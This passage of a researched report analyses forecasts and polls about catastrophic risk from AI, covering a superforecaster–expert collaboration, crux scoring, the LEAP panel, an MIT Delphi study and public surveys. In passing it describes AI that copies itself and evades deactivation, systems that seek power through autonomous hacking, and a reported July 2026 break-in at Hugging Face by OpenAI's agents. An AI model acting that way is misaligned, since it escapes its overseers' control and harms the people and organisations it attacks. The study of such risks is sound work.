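The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. The two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. About 35 of the calls had a moderator. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
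|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but their reasons make this weak evidence of progress. Three lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI. That counted as a reduction because the study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Carlsmith's scenario, in which humanity is disempowered, would not count if the population and the economy stayed above those thresholds.

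The narrow definition doesn't explain the gap, though. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the sceptics.

Simple misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement either. At the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned case left out an argument on the concerned group's own list, that human *survival* requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making this point, so it may not have come up much. But Eli and Soares made the same point against Carlsmith's six steps, and its omission is strange because the sceptics' own favourite argument was that extinction requires many things to go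 wrong.

### Scoring a crux

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and allotted about an hour each to four other questions, a few of which covered the same topics. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers used those estimates to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

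A dramatic event makes a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. The first score, called the value of information, therefore weights each change of mind by its likelihood. Suppose Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will go up to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 15.7%. A move from probability p to probability q scores

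D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the question's value to Alice is 0.35 times D for the rise plus 0.65 times D for the fall. The organisers compare this with the most she could possibly learn, which is whether the catastrophe happens. Her question is worth about 2% of that.

The second score, the value of discrimination, measures whether an answer would bring two people's estimates closer together. The organisers illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake puts catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 percentage points apart. Their example question is whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild".

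| | Chance | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The 22% is a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the organisers' logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

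Even that point depends on the compromise. If we use Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent person's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Yael therefore can't expect to become less worried. The gap narrows on average only if Yael overestimates the chance that METR will find these abilities. The averaging rule also means that a sceptic at 0.1% can't put the chance of ever reaching 1% above 10%, or their current figure would be too low.

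Small scores therefore result partly from the design of the exercise. They show only that neither side expects to be surprised, and both might still change their estimates if surprising evidence appeared.

### The best questions

The METR question was the best at narrowing the disagreement. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour version. The table shows it beside other leading questions. The starting median estimates were 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group.

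| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Two major powers spend a year in declared war | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
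| The computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 32% |

Finding the three abilities would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold. The concerned group's median would not change, because some members took such a finding as a sign that dangerous AI was close and others as a sign that the tests were working in time. Most of the expected narrowing between the groups comes from the opposite result, since the concerned group's median would fall to 22.8% if nobody found these abilities by the end of 2030.

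These numbers are also noisy. The concerned group's median chance of a "yes" was 40% when they spent ten minutes on almost the same METR question, and 25% when they spent an hour. That difference is much larger than the change in belief the question is supposed to produce.

For both groups, the most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would follow other superforecasters, and concerned participants would follow alignment researchers. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it wouldn't affect their estimate. The answer to that question would probably drive the groups further apart, because the researchers will most likely stay worried, which would raise the concerned group's median to about 32%. The organisers suspect that people would treat a peer's change of mind as a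 sign of new evidence, but they could also just be conforming, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Several familiar topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the government required tests before a model's release, or if AI became a partisan issue.

Most of the questions run until 2030 and can be answered early only with a "yes", so early answers will be the surprising ones. An early "yes" from METR would widen the gap between Blake and Yael to 30 points. One question to watch is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it seeks power, where the qualifying behaviour includes autonomous hacking. Sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026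 resembles the qualifying behaviour, but it doesn't settle the question, because the answer also depends on what the developer did to the system and why.

### What still divided them

Despite their different estimates of the risk, both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

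Sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Machines might keep failing at the last few important tasks, as self-driving cars have, and robots might lag far behind software. Society might also decide not to use what it had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

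| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagree less over longer periods and broader outcomes. Broadening the outcomes narrows the gap more than lengthening the period does. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. The sceptics think AI could plausibly make the world much worse this century, but they consider it very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

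The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's steps had the same doubt. They expected capable machines and thought them hard to make safe, but gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. The disagreement is in the same place in both results, though the results aren't fully independent, since both rely on the small community of superforecasters and date from the spring of 2023.

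Different views of history seem to underlie the disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thinks of the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated.

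Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about that last difference. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading, unless it also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to supply an argument, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. The first reader accepted this as a likely explanation but answered that long arguments about the future usually fail, even when there is a good reason for needing one. The institute would like to repeat the exercise on other disputed topics. The charge of special pleading would be hard to sustain if the same people trusted long arguments there too and their short-run forecasts were no less accurate as a result.

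## The LEAP panel and the MIT Delphi study

Grace's surveys can't show whether AI researchers have become more worried, because different people answer each round. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) by surveying the same people repeatedly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 5% by 2100. In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland had asked 272 other experts about AI catastrophes over the following five years. The average estimates for two kinds of risk exceeded 20%, but that study counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

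### Who sits on the panel

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and researchers at policy organisations. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. About a quarter of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Grace's list of conference authors probably under-represents employees of these companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison.

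Each survey, or wave, has a theme. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, which was about using AI to develop better AI. Over the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey, about three times as long as Grace's survey takes, and explained many of their answers in writing.

The institute words most questions so that anyone can check the answer later, which lets it find out who forecasts well. But questions worded this way can exclude events that people care about. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The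 institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them.

Surveying the same people again also shows whether a few members became much more alarmed or many became slightly more so. But members can skip waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, about four-fifths of the panel. If sceptics lose interest and stop answering, the median rises even though nobody has changed their mind. In a panel, researchers can check for this by comparing only the people who answered both times.

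LEAP also measures disagreement between experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty, which a survey that takes one number from each person can't do. When a question is about a quantity, such as the electricity that AI will use, members give a low, a middle and a high estimate. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement and half from uncertainty.

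The panel has so far had little time to show changes in belief. The eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The catastrophe forecasts date from the ninth wave, so they can't show a trend until the institute asks for them again.

### A vote share reported as a probability

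The panel's first paper, released in November 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. But the institute had actually asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of the progress made.

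Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and a writer there called titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through its consequences. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. If progress is rapid, she expects 85% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is then

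0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

Reporting 35% as her probability of rapid progress overstates it by half. The error is larger if she forecasts a vote of 23% and holds the same opinion of her colleagues, because her probability of rapid progress is then (23 − 20)/(85 − 20), or less than 5%.

Even her best forecast depends on how the institute scores it. The institute penalises the squared error, so she should report the average of the outcomes she expects, 35%. If it penalised the absolute error, she should report the median, which is 20% because progress probably won't be rapid.

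Most respondents probably didn't work any of this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. The 23% therefore probably combines some respondents' forecasts of a vote with others' probabilities of rapid progress, in unknown proportions.

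Ezra Karger, who helps run the panel, defended the design. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but forecasts can still be scored against the panel's votes. He also finds it useful to separate a person's own view from the group's. An expert who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully forecast what colleagues will say. The 2022 tournament relied on much the same reasoning, but it also asked for each person's own forecast, which this question didn't. As titotal points out, someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may believe that rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think that the panel will answer at random. To fix this, titotal proposes asking experts for their own probability first, then asking about the panel.

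The institute corrected the paper in three places. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". Karger maintains that the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't discredit the rest of the report, since it concerns one of 18 questions. The correction fixes the description but can't establish what respondents meant. Copies of the paper with the old wording still circulate.

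### The catastrophe forecasts

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The questions about catastrophe asked for probabilities directly, so they don't have this flaw. Members estimated the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, first unconditionally and then assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

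| AI-caused global catastrophe by | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, no condition | Experts, if progress is rapid | Superforecasters, no condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

The conditional medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The unconditional medians come from the Greek news site Insider.gr, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same unconditional expert figures for 2030 and 2050. The press account is the only source here for the 5% and the 2.4%.

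The experts' unconditional medians imply an annual hazard of 0.06% to 0.09% in each of the three periods. That is less than a tenth of the hazard implied by Hubinger's floor, even though his outcome, the death of everyone, is much harder to reach. The superforecasters' 2.4% is close to the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022, while the experts' 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave then. The experts' lower figure probably reflects who was asked rather than a fall in concern, since LEAP's experts are a far larger group than the tournament's AI experts and include economists and others who don't study AI risk.

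Respondents thought AI could kill on this scale through engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, an escalating nuclear conflict or a system that turned on humanity. One of the less worried members wrote that human decisions would probably still be involved, with AI in a supporting role. Members also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. All of them answered before the public learned in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

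The institute also asked about global catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. To find AI's share of the risk, the institute divided each person's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

These shares depend on what respondents count as caused by AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated dangers that don't involve AI as substantial risks. Two members could expect the same plague, designed by a terrorist with some help from a chatbot, and only one of them might attribute it to AI.

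Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who advises the panel and co-wrote its first paper, calls LEAP extremely valuable but thinks forecasting extinction is the wrong use of such methods. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which he also co-wrote, argues, as Shendruk does, that probabilities of existential catastrophe have little basis. LEAP's question is about a less extreme outcome, but the objection largely applies here too, because a good record of forecasting electricity use and cybercrime may be little evidence of who is right about the deaths of 800 million people.

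### Reading the slow and rapid forecasts

The table's medians are hard to read as one person's view, because different rows imply different chances of rapid progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only two scenarios, the 2030 figures would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, because 0.76 × 0.08% + 0.24 × 1% is about 0.3%. The 2050 figures would imply 25%, and the 2100 figures 37.5%. The scenarios describe progress up to 2030, so the chance should be the same in every row. Futures between slow and rapid progress may explain part of the mismatch, as may people's preference for round numbers.

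But as with the forecasts of Carlsmith's steps, medians can be inconsistent with each other even when each person's forecasts are consistent. Here are three imaginary experts who think only slow or rapid progress is possible.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 2% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Ben | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Cleo | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
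| **Median** | **50%** | **2%** | **10%** | **3.6%** |

Each person's overall risk is the average of their two conditional risks, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Averaging the medians in the same way gives 6%, far from the true median of 3.6%, because the median expert on one question is a different person from the median expert on the next. If everyone thinks faster progress is more dangerous, the overall median must lie between the slow and rapid medians, as LEAP's 5% does, but it could be anywhere in that range.

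The 23% in the panel's first paper was a forecast of a vote, so the 24% and 25% don't confirm it, even though the numbers are close.

The institute describes the rapid scenario as bringing a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the medians for 2030 differ by a factor of more than twelve. Learning that progress was rapid also tells an expert about other things that affect the risk, so the forecasts don't imply that experts think slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the danger.

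Suppose there is a 50% chance of a hostile race between countries. If there is a race, progress has an 80% chance of being rapid and catastrophe has a 9% chance. If there isn't, those chances are 20% and 1%. Only the race raises the risk, and the speed of progress has no effect on it. Someone who knows only that progress was rapid should put the chance of a race at 80% and the risk of catastrophe at 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1%, or 7.4%. Someone who knows only that it was slow should put the risk at 2.6%. The risk is almost three times as high when progress is rapid, but slowing progress without stopping the race wouldn't reduce it.

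The experts seem to believe that speed itself matters. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists alike said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They therefore probably see some of the gap as causal, but their answers don't show how much. A better question for measuring the causal effect would describe an intervention, such as a treaty limiting the computing power available to developers, and ask how the risk would change if everything else stayed the same.

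The slow scenario may also assume faster progress than its name suggests. In the panel's early waves, it included robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Bouchard puts the chance of reaching even that scenario's capabilities well below 0.1%. Most of the panel would surely consider that too low, but many people might expect slower progress than the scenario describes. If the ninth wave kept the same description, its 2% is the risk in a world with considerable progress, and the panel hasn't estimated the risk if AI stalls.

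### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. They first give anonymous estimates with reasons, then see the other experts' answers and reasons and may revise their own. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can back down without embarrassment. The procedure also exposes misunderstandings. If one expert says 2% because she is thinking of a million deaths and another says 30% because he is thinking of a stock-market crash, their written reasons should reveal that they are estimating the probability of different events. The risk is that experts move towards the group's view just to conform, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether they did so or learned something.

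For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. The experts worked in industry, universities, government and civil society, and many of them specialise in the risks of AI, unlike most of LEAP's members. The study grouped those risks into 24 categories, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated the severity of each category they knew about by dividing their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, between late 2025 and late 2030.

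They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no extra measures against AI's risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take sensible, cost-effective measures. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks that experts rated most severe under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
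|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | – |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. This became the headline result, but it is fragile. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient reference level and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The interval for false information already extends below 10%. One of the 24 categories is harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no column for this harm, and several experts said their ratings of it mostly reflected their confusion about the question.

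The 18 risks also can't be added up, because they overlap and aren't independent. A biological weapon designed with AI's help, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The researchers warned against combining the figures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). About all one can conclude is that the chance of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the chance of the most likely one, which the specialists in dangerous capabilities put at 21.5%.

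Several features of the study may have raised its estimates. The estimates are means rather than medians, they assume that nobody takes further precautions, and each comes from people who know that particular risk. The five severity boxes may also have raised them. An expert with no idea who spread the probability evenly across the boxes would put 20% on catastrophe, about as much as the highest averages in the table. The experts didn't do quite that, since an even spread would give an average severity of 3 out of 5 and the worst risks scored about 3.5. But experts who leaned partway towards an even spread may have given catastrophe a higher probability than they would have if asked about it directly.

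When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest, at 26.8%. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

### Fifty deaths, a million or 800 million

In LEAP's ninth wave, panelists also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. This threshold is much lower than the one for global catastrophe. The next table compares the three definitions.

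| | Deaths needed | Or other harm | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% (medians) |
| MIT study, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, rights or privacy | Late 2030 | Up to 21.5% for a single risk (mean) |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity, about 800 million | None | 2030 | Experts 0.3%, superforecasters 0.1% (medians) |
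| The same | The same | None | 2050 | Experts 2%, superforecasters 0.88% (medians) |

LEAP's two questions share the same panel, cause and 2050 deadline, so they show the threshold's effect most clearly. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths or $100 billion to a tenth of humanity cuts the experts' median from 62% to 2%, a factor of about 30. For superforecasters the factor is about 80. This effect is larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters on either question.

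The order of the two groups also reverses. Superforecasters give the smaller disaster a higher chance than experts do, and the larger one a lower chance. They evidently aren't complacent about AI in general. They doubt that a bad event will grow into an enormous one, which is also where the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument parted from him. (The public's median for the smaller disaster was only 35%.)

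The MIT definition is harder to rank by strictness, because its threshold is high for deaths but low for financial losses. Hurricane Katrina cost about $170 billion, so a loss three-fifths as large would qualify as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their scale may not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. Experts may also have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

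It is also unclear whether losses had to come from a single event. LEAP's question is about an event, while some of the MIT categories, such as inequality and environmental harm, describe damage that builds up. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate come to more than $100 billion, and LEAP's median expert expects the rate to rise even if AI progress is slow. AI isn't responsible for all of that, but an expert who added up losses this way could reach the threshold without imagining a disaster.

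The top severity level has no upper limit. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, describes the worst physical harm as more than a million deaths "or existential threat to humanity". An expert who expects a $100 billion cyberattack would choose the same level as one who expects extinction. The study therefore doesn't measure how likely its experts think existential catastrophe is.

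Much of the gap between the two panels may come from how severe an event must be to count. For dangerous capabilities alone, the MIT figure is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for a global catastrophe by 2030. But LEAP's experts gave a median 62% chance of a less severe "major harm event" by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031, which is much closer to the MIT figure. Saeri and colleagues likewise attribute the much lower figures from forecasting tournaments to a stricter definition.

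The different thresholds can't fully explain the gap. Any event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion also meets LEAP's milder test, so the threshold alone should have made the MIT panel's number lower. But the MIT panel gave a single category of risk a higher chance than LEAP's experts gave to a harm event from any use of AI. The civilisation-scale damage that only the MIT study counts might explain some of the difference, but probably not much, since LEAP's experts gave only a 5% chance, even with rapid progress, that five or more of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, and two already are. The MIT experts were probably more worried to begin with, or the answer format and the use of means made them seem so.

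Most readers saw these numbers without the definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that "could kill millions". The experts' figure also covers financial losses without any deaths. The University of Queensland's own announcement (2026) was better because it listed deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternatives.

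Researchers make similar slips. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was roughly 3%, and the superforecasters' was far lower. Saeri and colleagues attribute the 3% figure to the tournament's forecasters in general, and the Australian site IDM repeated it in its report on their study.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a tool that deliberately varies the threshold. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a set of AI models that forecast catastrophes every week, at several levels of severity and under faster or slower progress. The models can answer dozens of versions of a question, which would tire human respondents, but their answers aren't evidence of what people believe. In its launch post, the institute contrasted the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050 with "a 25% chance of human extinction", which it attributed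 to Dario Amodei, although he hadn't specified extinction.

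## What the public says, and how the answer format changes it

In October 2025, just over half of American adults said that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Ten weeks earlier, the polling company YouGov had asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 16% picked AI. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in ten weeks, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between the questions.

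Pollsters ask people how worried they are about extinction, how likely they think it is in words such as "very likely", and, much less often, what numerical probability they would give it. The answers aren't interchangeable. A parent can worry constantly about a one-in-a-million danger to a child, while hardly anyone worries about the death of the sun, which is certain. Two people who both put a disaster at 10% may call it "somewhat likely" and "not very likely". Only a number can be compared directly with the experts' forecasts, but it is also extremely sensitive to how researchers ask for it.

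### How worried are you?

In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of 1,110 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned. In a British YouGov poll from before the warnings of September 2026, 75% of 1,287 adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

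Many people who would say yes to the British question could consistently say no to the American one, because something can pose a threat without ever doing harm, and a threat to humanity needn't threaten everyone's life. Britons therefore aren't necessarily twice as worried as Americans.

How worried people say they are also depends on more than how likely they think a catastrophe is. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Perhaps liberals had seen more evidence of danger, or found it more convincing. But saying "I'm concerned" may also have become a way of objecting to AI companies, or to a president who, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), has called fears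 of extinction a hoax. We can't tell from answers to the worry question whether expectations of danger or political loyalties changed.

### What "53% say likely" means

The October 2025 majority comes from a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll of 1,770 American adults. Respondents rated how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
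|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| AI will help us solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 32% | 14% |

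The pollster gives the total for "AI will destroy humanity" as 53%, because the two parts are rounded. The 53% is the share of respondents who called this outcome likely, not the probability they assigned to it. Suppose that "likely" strictly means a probability above 50%. The same poll result would then be compatible with an average probability of 27%, if everyone who said "likely" meant 51% and everyone else meant zero, or of almost 77%, if the first group meant 100% and the second meant 50%.

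Even that range depends on respondents using "somewhat likely" only for probabilities above 50%, and they don't have to. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster might find "not very likely" too dismissive and choose "somewhat likely" instead.

The question has no deadline either. A constant annual risk of 0.1% adds up to a total risk of more than 50% after about 690 years. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI in the second half of this century imply a risk of 0.007% a year. If that rate never changed, the total risk would pass 50% after about 10,000 years. A superforecaster who took "at some point in the future" literally could therefore call the destruction of humanity likely and still put its probability by 2100 well below 1%.

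Some of the answers seem to be weak evidence of what respondents believe. A majority called each of the five predictions likely, although some are hard to reconcile. Given the totals, at least 24% of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. It's more plausible that many people were inclined to agree with whatever prediction they read, which psychologists call acquiescence, than that they thought a machine less intelligent than we are might escape our control.

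Respondents also had no "not sure" option. Elsewhere in the same poll, 38% chose that option when asked whether the American economy was in a recession, which is a much easier question. Just before the five predictions, 47% said AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity. So at least 6% of the sample said AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't describe its effect as mostly negative. A few of them may expect centuries of benefits first, or welcome our replacement by machines. Others were probably answering a long questionnaire without much thought.

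A different poll, reported by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, produced half that figure. In May and June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. But this poll surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, and "go extinct" is more exact than "destroy humanity", which could describe the ruin of ordinary life. The two polls therefore don't show that fear halved in the seven months between them.

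### After the warnings of September 2026

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, less than a week after Hubinger's post. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. People who voted for each side in the 2024 presidential election were equally likely to choose "almost certainly". The left was more likely than the right to see a significant risk (26% to 17%).

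SmarterArticles adds the three groups together to get 63%, compared with 53% earlier, and concludes that the warnings increased belief in the danger, but the two polls offered different answers, so the totals can't be compared this way. A person who puts the chance at 5%, like the median researcher in Grace's 2023 survey, could reasonably call that a moderate risk in September and "not very likely" the previous October. The most extreme answers are a little closer in meaning, and the newer figure is lower, with 17% choosing "almost certainly" compared with 20% who had chosen "very likely". Belief may well have risen that week, but a pollster would have to repeat an old question word for word to show it.

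Answers about what to do also depend on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. The same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few of 2,051 adults wanted to stop AI completely, and that people preferred to slow it down. Most did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

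British pollsters reacted even faster. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). The outcome in question is clearer than in either of the big American polls, since respondents can't take "all human life" ending to mean a ruined economy. But the answer options are vaguer. People insure their houses against fires they consider very improbable, and they would presumably call a house fire a realistic prospect, so a majority for "realistic" would be compatible with a typical probability of 1%. YouGov's analysis that month, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, also covers feeling rather than probability.

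### AI beside nuclear war, climate change and the apocalypse

Asking people to compare risks avoids some of these problems, because they don't need to agree on what "likely" means. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to choose from a list up to three causes most likely to lead to human extinction.

| Cause | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
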